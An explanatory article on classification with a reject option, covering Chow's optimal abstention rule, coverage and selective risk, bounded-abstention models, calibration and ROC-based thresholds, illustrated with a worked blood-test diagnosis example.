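# Classification with a Reject Option: The Abstention Label K+1 and the Risk That Weighs Abstaining Against Error

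## What does an extra "abstain" label mean?

In machine learning, classification with a reject option uses classifiers that may decline to answer. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Ordinarily it names a class for every input, even when the evidence is weak. A classifier with a reject option can also output the label K+1, which means it abstains. C. K. Chow worked out the theory for fully known probabilities in papers published in 1957 and 1970. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists "selective classification", "no-decision classification" and "classification with abstention" as names for much the same thing.

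The usual example is medical diagnosis. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) points out that when a cheap test leaves a diagnosis in doubt, it is better to order a more expensive test than to guess. A doctor may also hesitate because the patient seems to have a condition the test wasn't designed to detect. Researchers have used the label K+1 for both kinds of hesitation, but they penalize it differently in the two cases.

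### Posteriors, losses and risk

For example, a blood test might sort patients into two classes, healthy (1) and ill (2), so K = 2. The input x is the level of a single marker. Half the patients are ill. Healthy patients' readings follow a bell curve centred on 30, and ill patients' readings follow one centred on 60. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10.

The posterior p(y|x) is the probability of class y given the input x. At a reading of 45, midway between the curves, the posterior of illness is 0.5. At 50 it is 0.82 and at 60 it is 0.99.

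A loss assigns a number to each combination of true label and output. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the whole population, so under the 0/1 loss it equals the error rate. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible risk, and under the 0/1 loss it always chooses the class with the largest posterior. Here it labels patients with readings above 45 ill and those with readings below 45 healthy. It still gets about 6.7% of patients wrong because the two curves overlap, and more training data would not help. Most of those errors fall on readings near 45, which is the reason to let the classifier abstain there.

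In practice nobody knows the posterior, so a neural network has to estimate it. The network produces one score per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Scores of 1.0 for healthy and 2.5 for ill become 0.18 and 0.82. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the true class. With these scores, the cross-entropy is 0.20 if the patient is ill and 1.70 if healthy.

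The error count is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A small change to the network usually leaves it the same, so training has no direction to follow. Cross-entropy therefore serves as a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex substitute for the true loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also leads to the minimum of the true risk as the training data grow. Consistency is relative to a particular true loss, so a surrogate that is consistent for ordinary error may not be consistent when the loss includes a penalty for abstaining.

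### Coverage and selective risk

An error rate alone does not describe a classifier that sometimes abstains. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which under the 0/1 loss is the error rate among the answers.

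Suppose ten patients take the blood test. The classifier answers for eight of them, gets one of the eight wrong, and abstains on the other two. Its coverage is 8/10 = 0.8 and its selective risk is 1/8 = 0.125. If it had answered for all ten, it would have got one of the two doubtful patients wrong, for an error rate of 2/10. Abstaining lowers the error rate among its answers from 20% to 12.5% but leaves two patients without a diagnosis.

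Each number is easy to improve by making the other worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can reach zero risk simply by rejecting every input. The pair is still the standard description of an abstaining classifier, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines both numbers the same way.

### Doubtful inputs and strange inputs

A reading of 45 is a poor basis for a diagnosis because healthy and ill patients produce it equally often. A reading of 150 is also a poor basis, because hardly any patient of either class produces it. The posterior doesn't show this, because it only compares the two classes with each other. At 150 the healthy curve is far lower than the ill one, so the posterior of illness differs from 1 by only about two parts in a hundred trillion. The density measures how common a reading is overall, and at 150 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its value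 at 60. A classifier that uses only the posterior will call this patient ill with near-total confidence, even though a broken instrument or a third disease is a more likely explanation.

The two grounds for abstaining are ambiguity rejection, which applies when the largest posterior probability is too low, and distance rejection, which applies when the density of the input is too low. Dubuisson described both in a 1990 book on diagnosis by pattern recognition, and Dubuisson and Masson (1993) treated them in a paper on decision rules with incomplete knowledge about classes.

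Dubuisson later used both kinds of rejection with engineers from the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999). They had measurements from one fresh catalyst and one aged to the legal emission limit, but none from the stages between, because ageing each catalyst takes a long run on an engine bench. Their program named a class only if its posterior exceeded 0.7, and it separately rejected any measurement whose estimated density fell below 0.02. They also marked out two regions of the rejected space, one for catalysts that were unfamiliar but probably still good and one for catalysts worse than the aged reference. They had no examples from either region, so they assumed a uniform density there. They admitted that this assumption was wrong for real catalysts, and they had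 not yet measured false-alarm rates on the road.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind novelty rejection, as does *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The survey also widens the first kind beyond overlapping classes to include regions where the model is too simple for the true pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved boundary. Novel inputs may come from faulty sensors, gradual change in the population, or someone trying to fool the classifier.

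*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* adds a third kind, "accuracy rejection", in which the classifier abstains on any input it cannot label without its accuracy dropping below a set level, whether the input is ambiguous, novel or neither.

### Two loss tables for one label

In the first reading, K+1 is an action. Every input belongs to one of the K classes, so K+1 is never the correct label, and outputting it incurs a fixed loss c between 0 and 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues use this loss. In the second reading, K+1 is a class. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source or class absent from the training data, and puts them all into "one big OOD class" whose correct label is K+1. Its loss is zero only when the output matches the true label, and the simplest such loss is the 0/1 loss.

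With K = 2 the extra label is 3, and the two tables look like this:

| True label | K+1 as an action: output 1 | output 2 | output 3 | K+1 as a class: output 1 | output 2 | output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 0 | 1 | c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (ill) | 1 | 0 | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (outside) | never occurs | never occurs | never occurs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first table, the loss for abstaining is c, whether the patient is healthy or ill. In the second, it is 1, the same as for a wrong diagnosis.

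Each table gives rise to a mixed risk, a weighted sum of ordinary error and a term for the label K+1. From the first comes the abstention-cost risk:

abstention-cost risk = P(answers and is wrong) + c × P(abstains)

It trades wrong answers against missing ones. The same quantity equals coverage × selective risk + c × (1 − coverage), which ties it to the two numbers above. From the second table comes the α-risk, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

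α-risk = (1 − α) × risk on inputs from the known classes + α × risk on outside inputs

It trades mistakes on familiar inputs, abstentions included, against failures to flag unfamiliar ones.

The ten patients show that the two risks can differ widely. With c = 0.2, the abstention-cost risk is 1/10 + 0.2 × 2/10 = 0.14. Answering every time would have given a risk of 0.20, so the two abstentions reduced the risk, as they would for any c below 0.5. In the second table, the same two abstentions count as errors, so the risk on the known classes is 3/10, compared with 2/10 for the classifier that always answers.

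In the second table, doubt between the known classes never justifies abstaining, because naming the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time, while abstaining on a known-class input is always wrong. The label is worth using only because the input may come from outside the known classes, and the optimal rule for the α-risk has to account for that possibility. Chow's rule, which is optimal for the abstention-cost risk, needs only the posterior. It answers with the most probable class if that class's posterior is at least 1 − c and abstains otherwise.

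If we add five samples from patients with a third disease, and the abstaining classifier flags four of them and diagnoses the fifth as healthy or ill, its risk on outside inputs is 1/5. The classifier that always answers has a risk of 1 on those inputs. At α = 0.5, the abstaining classifier has a much lower α-risk, 0.25 against 0.60. At α = 0.1, its α-risk is slightly higher, 0.29 against 0.28, and the two are equal at α = 1/9. If α equals the true share of outside inputs among all the inputs a classifier receives, the α-risk is its overall error rate. Fang and colleagues treat that share as unknown, because it cannot be estimated from training data that contain no outside inputs.

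Both tables are special cases of a more general model. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) assign separate costs to abstaining on a known-class input, answering on an outside input and abstaining on an outside input. Setting the first cost to c and removing the outside inputs gives the left-hand table. Setting the costs to 1, 1 and 0, with the 0/1 loss for ordinary answers, gives the right-hand one. A hospital would probably want something between the two, since a second test for a known disease rarely does as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) also combine the two problems, which they say call for abstention "for subtly different reasons". They minimise a weighted sum of wrong answers on known-class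 inputs and all answers on outside ones, and cap the share of inputs that the classifier may reject.

### Three designs

The simplest way to build an abstaining classifier is to train an ordinary one and put a threshold on its confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the largest softmax value as the measure of confidence. In the blood test, if the softmax values match the true posteriors, a threshold of 0.8 means abstaining on readings between about 40.4 and 49.6. The network needs no retraining. If the aim is only to discard the least certain share of inputs, the softmax values need only rank the inputs correctly. A fixed threshold of 1 − c requires more, because it treats the softmax values as accurate probabilities. No threshold of this kind will make the classifier abstain on the reading of 150.

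A second design adds a separate function r(x), called the rejector. The classifier h answers when r(x) is positive and abstains otherwise. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) defines the loss as 1 if r(x) > 0 and h(x) is wrong, c if r(x) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise. One can train the two functions together or fit the rejector to an existing classifier, which is useful when the classifier took days to train. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) justified the extra function by showing that thresholding confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier.

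The third design gives the network K+1 scores instead of K, and the classifier abstains when the last score is at least as high as all the others. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). This design can reproduce any classifier that has a separate rejector r. Setting the extra score to the highest class score minus r(x) makes it abstain on exactly the same inputs, but that score can be a more complicated function than either of the two it combines.

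Mao and colleagues give an example where that matters. Points are spread evenly over a disc. On one side of a straight line, the two labels are equally likely at every point, and on the other side, a second straight line separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier with a linear rejector solves the problem exactly, but linear scores for the two classes and the abstain label cannot, because the abstain score would have to bend where the higher-scoring class changes. The objection is weaker for deep networks, which can produce such bends.

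Hendrickx and colleagues sort the designs by the information available to the rejector. A threshold on confidence depends on the classifier's output, and an extra score is part of the classifier itself. A rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier has only the input to work with, so people use it mostly for novelty rejection. The kinds of rejection a model can support also depend on what it estimates. Logistic regression and standard neural networks estimate the posterior but not the density of inputs, so they suit ambiguity rejection. Outlier detectors model that density without distinguishing the classes. A model of the joint distribution of inputs and labels can serve both ambiguity and novelty rejection, but it is hard to estimate well with many input features.

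The extra score is difficult to train because no training example is labeled K+1. In the first reading, no input has K+1 as its true label, and in the second, the inputs that have it are missing from the training data. Ordinary cross-entropy over K+1 outputs would therefore only push the last score down, until the classifier never abstained.

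## When is it best to abstain?

The question first arose with machines that read cheques. In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked on recognising digits and symbols printed in magnetic ink at Burroughs, an American maker of office equipment. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine compared it with the signal expected for each possible character. Worn print and electrical noise could leave a signal about equally close to two of the expected signals. One safeguard was to reject a character when the second-best match came within a set fraction of the best.

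In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow looked for the rule that gives a character-reading machine the lowest average cost. The machine had K+1 possible decisions, one for each character and one for rejection, and each combination of true character and decision had its own cost. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

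### The rule at a single input

When the posterior is known exactly, predicting class y at an input x has an expected loss of 1 − p(y|x), the probability that y is wrong. The best class to predict is therefore the most probable one, with an expected loss of 1 − max p(y|x). Abstaining has a loss of c. Chow's rule is to answer if 1 − max p(y|x) ≤ c, or equivalently if the largest posterior is at least 1 − c, and to abstain otherwise. When the two losses are equal, either choice is optimal.

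The decision at one input has no effect on the cost at any other, so taking the cheaper option everywhere gives the lowest possible risk:

minimum risk = 𝔼[min(1 − max p(y|x), c)]

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the class distributions, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) derives the rule in a form that covers both discrete and continuous measurements.

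If an input has three possible classes with posteriors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best answer is class 1, which is wrong with probability 0.4. Abstaining therefore has a risk 0.1 lower than answering when c = 0.3, and 0.1 higher when c = 0.5. The second-largest posterior doesn't affect these decisions, so they would be the same with posteriors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, although a rule that compared the two best matches might treat the two inputs differently.

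Abstaining is never the best choice if c exceeds (K−1)/K, which is 1/2 for two classes and 2/3 for three. The K posteriors sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the best guess is wrong with probability at most (K−1)/K. Answering therefore has a lower expected loss than abstaining at every input. When c = 0, the classifier should answer only when it is certain. Chow described such an error-free system in 1957. It is useful only if the noise is limited enough that some signals could have come from just one character. In the blood test, every reading is possible for both healthy and ill patients, so a classifier with c = 0 would abstain on everyone.

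Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that problems with an abstention cost c above 1/2 are fundamentally harder, because more than one class can then have a posterior of 1 − c or more. When c is below 1/2, at most one class can, so it is enough to check whether any class does. When c is 0.6 and the posteriors are 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, two classes pass the threshold of 0.4, and the classifier also has to work out which of them is more probable.

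### When some errors are worse than others

Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for some errors being worse than others. In its example, a machine that misreads a four may do less harm by reading it as an asterisk than as a nine, presumably because a nine would pass as a valid amount.

Write L(y, a) for the cost of output a when the true class is y. The expected cost of output a at input x is then

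Σ p(y|x) L(y, a), summed over the K classes y,

and the optimal rule computes this for all K+1 outputs and picks the smallest. If abstaining costs c whatever the true class, the classifier should abstain when even the cheapest label has an expected cost above c. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* calls the expected cost of a label the conditional risk, and notes that a threshold on it is also optimal when a constraint takes the place of the cost.

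The general rule reduces to Chow's rule when there are only three costs, one for any error, one for any rejection and one for any correct answer. In that case, as Chow showed in 1970,

c = (cost of rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If a correct reading gains 1 unit, a rejection loses 1 and an error loses 9, then c = (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2.

In the blood test, suppose missing an illness has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.2, and a second test 0.1. Let p be the posterior probability of illness. Labeling the patient healthy has an expected loss of p, and labeling the patient ill has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − p). The classifier should label the patient healthy when p is at most 0.1, label the patient ill when p is at least 0.5, and abstain and order the second test in between. If both errors had a loss of 1, it would order the second test for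 every p between 0.1 and 0.9. The smaller loss for false alarms halves that range, because above 0.5 the expected loss from a false alarm is less than the loss from testing again. In general, if the two errors have losses a and b, abstaining can be best only if its loss is less than ab/(a + b), which is 1/2 when both errors have a loss of 1 and 1/6 here.

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) applies two thresholds of this kind to a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, using data on 768 women of Pima Indian heritage. The thresholds come from the ROC curve, which plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at each possible threshold. In one setting, a missed case had a cost of 100, a false alarm 50 and a rejection 12.5, while correct diagnoses of diabetes and of health had gains of 50 and 25. If the posterior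 probabilities were exact, rejecting would be best only when the probability of diabetes was between 0.30 and 0.375. Halving the costs of the two errors removes this range, and in four of the seven settings rejecting was never worthwhile.

Tortorella reported that rejection helped in all three remaining settings, but the comparison is flawed because it weights each class by its share of patients only in the totals without rejection. With the same weights in both totals, rejection raises the average benefit from −40.0 to −10.7 in the setting that penalizes errors most heavily and from −7.2 to −3.9 in the next setting. In the setting with the narrow band, it lowers the benefit from 9.2 to 5.0. Only about 150 patients were available for choosing and testing the thresholds, so the loss in that setting may be due to chance.

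### How many abstentions does it take to avoid one error?

Now suppose the classifier abstains whenever the largest posterior is below 1 − t, where the threshold t need not equal the cost c. Let R(t) be the share of inputs on which it abstains and E(t) the share of all inputs that it gets wrong. In a 1970 paper, Chow found a simple relation between R(t) and E(t).

Lower the threshold slightly, from t to t − dt. The classifier now also abstains on inputs whose largest posterior is between 1 − t and 1 − t + dt. Its answers to those inputs were wrong with probability very close to t. If they make up a share dR of all inputs, abstaining on them removes errors amounting to t dR, and it also removes correct answers amounting to (1 − t) dR. The change in the error rate is therefore

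dE = −t dR

At t = 0.2, avoiding one more error takes five more abstentions. If an error adds 1 to the risk and an abstention adds c = 0.2, those five abstentions add as much risk as the error, so the best threshold is t = c. Above c, avoiding an error takes fewer abstentions, so lowering the threshold reduces the risk; below c, it takes more, so lowering the threshold further increases the risk. The first abstentions therefore avoid the most errors each. Chow remarked that this agreed with practical experience, in which removing the last few errors required excessive rejection.

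Adding up the small changes from 0 to t gives the error rate itself:

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

The minimum risk is ∫₀ᶜ R(t) dt. It is zero when c = 0, because abstaining then incurs no loss, and each small increase in c adds that amount to the loss on every input where the classifier abstains.

Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and the posterior p of class 2 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The classifier abstains when the largest posterior is below 1 − t, which happens when p is between t and 1 − t, so R = 1 − 2t. When p is below t, the classifier predicts class 1 and is wrong with probability p. This contributes ∫₀ᵗ p dp = t²/2 to the error, and inputs with p above 1 − t contribute the same amount, so E = t². These results agree with dE = −t dR, because a small change dt changes E by 2t dt and R by −2 dt.

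| Cost c (threshold t = c) | Abstains | Errors, as share of all inputs | Errors among answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 9% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.09 |

At c = 0.2, the classifier abstains on 60% of inputs and misclassifies 4%, so its risk is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. If it always answered, its risk would be 0.25. Raising the abstention rate from 0 to 20% reduces the error by nine percentage points, while raising it from 60% to 80% reduces the error by only three.

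The classifier abstains this often because the example contains so many doubtful inputs. The blood test has far fewer. With a loss of 1 for either error, as before, and c = 0.2, the classifier abstains on 12.5% of patients and cuts its errors from 6.7% to 2.5% of all patients, which lowers the risk from 0.067 to 0.050. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved a general limit on abstention. The optimal classifier abstains only on inputs where its error probability would be at least c, so the abstention rate is at most 1/c times the error rate without abstention. For the blood test, that limit is about 33%.

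The abstention rate R need not change smoothly with the cost c. Chow gave an example with two flat distributions that partly overlap, in which half of all inputs fall in the overlap and each class is equally likely there. For any c below 1/2, the classifier abstains on the whole overlap and makes no errors. For any c above 1/2, it never abstains and misclassifies 25% of inputs. Only a classifier that sometimes decides at random could reach an abstention rate between 0 and 50%. This matters when someone fixes the abstention rate instead of the cost.

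### Estimating the error rate without labels

People had to inspect large numbers of characters to find a recognition machine's errors, but the machine recorded its own rejections. Chow pointed out that the relation between E and R makes the inspection unnecessary. One runs the classifier on unlabelled inputs, records the abstention rate at each threshold up to t, and computes E(t) from the integral. This amounts to summing 1 minus the largest posterior for each answered input and dividing by the total number of inputs.

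If the posteriors are right, this estimate is even more precise than counting errors on the same number of labelled inputs. Fukunaga and Kessell proved this in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972), which is in Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Counting errors records each answer as 0 or 1, which adds chance variation that the error probability doesn't have. In the example with evenly spread posteriors and no abstention, the error count has nine times the variance, so counting errors would take nine times as many labelled inputs to reach the same precision.

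The estimate of the error rate fails when the posteriors are wrong, because it relies on an answer with a posterior of 0.9 being wrong one time in ten. Fukunaga and Kessell tested this on simulated data with eight measurements per input. The classifier used the correct family of distributions, the normal, but estimated the means and covariances from samples of various sizes. The error rate computed from its abstentions "drastically underestimates" its actual error rate. The classifier also performed worse when training data were scarce, and Fukunaga and Kessell recommended, as a rule of thumb, at least ten training examples per class for every measurement.

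A year later they published a method that needs no formula for the posterior. For two classes, it finds the two labelled examples nearest to each unlabelled input and records 1/2 if their labels differ and 0 if they agree. With enough labelled examples, the lowest possible error rate without abstention lies between the average of these numbers and twice that average. In the example with evenly spread posteriors, the bounds are 1/6 and 1/3, and the true value is 1/4. The bounds are wide, but they don't depend on the classifier's confidence estimates.

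### When the posteriors are wrong

Wrong posteriors also undermine Chow's rule itself. Suppose a hospital trains the blood-test classifier on data in which half the patients are ill, then uses it in a clinic where only one in five is. The classifier now overstates the odds of illness by a factor of four. When it gives a probability of illness of 0.8, the true probability is 0.5. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 accepts that diagnosis, even though it is wrong half the time. The rule also abstains on patients whose estimated probability of being healthy is 0.6, although the true probability is 0.86.

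Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but make the classifier abstain on even more healthy patients, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single threshold gets the risk below 0.050. Using separate thresholds of 0.94 for "ill" and 0.5 for "healthy" restores the optimal rule, because both correspond to a true probability of 0.8. Errors then fall from 2.5% to 1.9% of patients, abstentions from 12.5% to 9.0%, and the risk from 0.050 to 0.038.

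Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, argued that the main problem with Chow's rule is that one threshold generally can't produce the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when estimated posteriors contain significant errors. Their rule gives each class i its own threshold Tᵢ and accepts the most probable class only if its estimated posterior reaches that threshold. They proved that for any rejection rate, some set of thresholds makes the accuracy on accepted inputs equal to or higher than under Chow's rule. This holds because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule, so any improvement in practice depends on finding better thresholds.

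The rejection thresholds can be chosen by a search on labelled data. The search starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. It then tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It repeats this step until no change improves accuracy without exceeding a maximum rejection rate. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

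Fumera and colleagues tested the method on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 10,944 pixels in five classes, such as sugar beet, stubble and bare soil. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. With both classifiers, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to compare the two rules. That favours the rule with five thresholds over the rule with one, so the experiment probably overstates the gain.

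Separate thresholds require labelled validation data from the population in which the classifier will work, with enough examples of each class near its threshold, and a rare class may have too few. The thresholds can also withhold a label but cannot change it. In the clinic, a patient with a reading of 47 appears more likely to be ill, but the true probability that the patient is healthy is about 0.69. At c = 0.4 the classifier should call this patient healthy, but separate thresholds allow only "ill" or no answer.

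Calibration also deals with that case. A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs given the same set of estimated posteriors, each class's frequency equals its estimated posterior. In the clinic, dividing the odds of illness by four is enough, and this requires knowing the share of ill patients but no labelled readings. Once the whole set of posteriors is calibrated, the comparison of expected costs applies to the estimates as it did to the true posteriors. Chow's rule is then the best rule based on those estimates alone, and separate thresholds can't improve on it.

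It is not enough to check the weaker condition that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time overall. Half of those answers might name class 1 and be right 90% of the time, while the other half name class 2 and are right 70% of the time. The classifier would pass this check, but at c = 0.2 it should abstain on the second half.

Even full calibration can't restore information missing from the estimates. A classifier that assigned a 50% chance of illness to every patient in the original blood test would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help decide which patients to abstain on. The ideal rejector for an imperfect classifier would also account for how wrong the estimates are at each input. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives this for classifiers judged by cross-entropy, where the optimal decision to reject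 depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the estimated and true posteriors. Since the true posteriors are unknown, such a rejector has to be learned from data.

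## What if no one can put a price on abstaining?

Chow's rule needs a number c, the cost of an abstention as a fraction of the cost of an error, and often nobody can supply it. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient and a second test takes up staff time, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, describe such costs as having different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how many needless handovers are as bad as one driving error.

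Guessing c, the cost of abstaining, is risky. In the simulations in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005), the assumed cost had a large effect on how many inputs the classifier left unlabelled. Pietraszek therefore proposed two models that replace the cost with a limit. The bounded-improvement model caps the selective risk and maximises coverage. The bounded-abstention model sets a minimum coverage and minimises the selective risk.

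The first suits a laboratory that must keep errors among its reported diagnoses below 1%, and the second suits a clinic with a limited number of human reviewers. If 100 cases arrive every hour and the reviewers can handle 20, the classifier may abstain on at most 20% of cases, whatever the penalty for abstaining.

### One rule for all three problems

Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that the two bounded models and the cost-based model have the same kind of optimal solution. The classifier predicts the same class as the Bayes classifier whenever it answers. Whether it answers depends on the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of that prediction, which under the 0/1 loss is 1 minus the largest posterior:

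- if r(x) < t, answer
- if r(x) = t, answer with probability ν
- if r(x) > t, abstain

The three models differ only in how they set t and ν. In the cost-based model, t = c and ν can be anything. For a minimum coverage, one raises t until the classifier answers the required share of inputs. For a cap on selective risk, one raises t until the average of r(x) over answered inputs reaches the cap.

The proof first replaces the classifier's predictions with those of the Bayes classifier and keeps the original abstentions. Coverage stays the same, and the selective risk can't rise because the Bayes classifier has the lowest expected loss at every input. The second step is to choose which inputs to answer.

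With a minimum coverage, suppose the classifier answers some inputs with a high r(x) and abstains on others with a lower one. Swapping equal shares of the two groups keeps coverage the same and lowers the selective risk, so the original choice was not optimal. With a cap λ on selective risk, let s(x) be the probability of answering input x. The cap then amounts to

𝔼[s(x)(r(x) − λ)] ≤ 0

Answering an input with r(x) below λ adds λ − r(x) to a reserve, and answering one with r(x) above λ uses up r(x) − λ of it. To answer as many inputs as possible, the classifier should answer all those below λ, then the others in order of increasing r(x) until the reserve runs out. The value of r(x) at that point is the threshold t.

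The example with evenly spread posteriors shows how to convert one kind of limit into another. With threshold t, the classifier answers a fraction 2t of inputs and misclassifies a fraction t² of all inputs, so its selective risk is t/2. A minimum coverage of 60% gives t = 0.3 and a selective risk of 15%. A 10% cap on selective risk gives t = 0.2 and a coverage of 40%. Abstention costs of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same two classifiers.

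The threshold for a 10% cap is 0.2, not 0.1, because the cap applies to the average risk of the answers, and most answers are less risky than the threshold allows. Setting the threshold at 0.1 would halve coverage to 20% and reduce the selective risk to 5%, which is stricter than the cap requires. The gap between the threshold and the selective risk is wider in the blood test, where a threshold of 0.2 gives a selective risk of just under 3%.

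Setting a limit also determines how many extra abstentions are accepted to avoid one more error. In the example with evenly spread posteriors, a 1% cap gives t = 0.02, so avoiding the last error takes 50 extra abstentions. A laboratory that would not order 50 second tests to prevent one wrong diagnosis has set its cap too low. When the inputs become harder, a fixed cap leads to more abstentions, while a fixed coverage leads to more errors.

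The rule is still optimal for a classifier other than the Bayes classifier, provided r(x) is that classifier's own expected loss. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order can replace r(x), as long as the threshold is adjusted to match.

### Why the classifier may have to toss a coin

The probability ν matters when many inputs have the same conditional risk. Suppose half of all patients get a clear test result, which always leads to the right diagnosis. The other half get an unclear result, and the best diagnosis for them is wrong 40% of the time. The hospital caps the selective risk at 10%. Answering only the clear cases meets the cap with a coverage of 50%, while answering every case gives a selective risk of 20%, which exceeds it. Answering a random third of the unclear cases as well as all the clear ones raises coverage to 67% and brings the selective risk to exactly 10%.

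No abstention cost c makes this rule the only one with the lowest risk, for the same reason as in Chow's example of two flat distributions. At c = 0.4, answering all, none or a random share of the unclear cases gives the same risk.

Treating identical patients differently by chance may be hard to defend in a hospital. Random choice is often unnecessary, because with a continuous measurement usually only a negligible share of inputs falls exactly at the threshold. If the tied inputs differ in some other respect, the classifier can use that difference to choose which ones to answer, since only the share it answers affects the result.

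Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, derived the same randomised rule for two classes and a capped abstention rate. They credit Chow's 1957 paper with the solution for the case without ties. They also set the threshold from unlabelled inputs, which is possible because measuring coverage requires no labels. To keep the classifier within the cap, they subtract a safety margin from the cap. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, their formula gives a margin of about 28 percentage points, so a classifier with a 20% cap could never abstain. The sampling error of a 20% abstention rate measured on that many inputs is only 0.4 points, so the formula is far too cautious to use directly.

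### Thresholds from a ROC curve

Pietraszek's method, like Tortorella's, uses a ROC curve to set two thresholds on a single score. When the costs are known, the slope of the curve determines both thresholds.

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the ratio of the score's density among ill patients to its density among healthy ones. Multiplying it by the ratio of ill to healthy patients gives the odds of illness at that score. If both errors have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, Pietraszek's formulas put the thresholds at odds of c/(1 − c) and (1 − c)/c, which correspond to posteriors of c and 1 − c, the same as in Chow's rule. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects Tortorella's ROC method with a generalised form of Chow's rule in the same way. Because the ROC curve comes from labelled data, the method works even if the estimated posteriors are too high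 or too low, as long as they rank patients correctly.

The bounded models have no such formula, so Pietraszek searched for their thresholds numerically. The best solution can lie between two corners of the ROC curve, where it requires a random mixture of two classifiers. Pietraszek's program interpolated between thresholds instead, because this made the results vary less. *On the Use of ROC Analysis for the Optimization of Abstaining Classifiers* (Pietraszek, 2007) later gave an efficient algorithm for both bounded models.

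### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that keeps the selective risk within a cap on one sample may not do so on the next. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled cases that it did not use for training. At some threshold, the classifier answers 1,000 of them and gets 10 wrong. The observed selective risk is 1%, but the true risk may well be higher.

Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the true risk with the binomial distribution. If the classifier makes k errors in n answers, the bound b is the solution of

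Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true selective risk is b. If the true risk were above b, k or fewer errors would be even less likely, so the bound fails with probability at most δ. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, b is about 1.7%.

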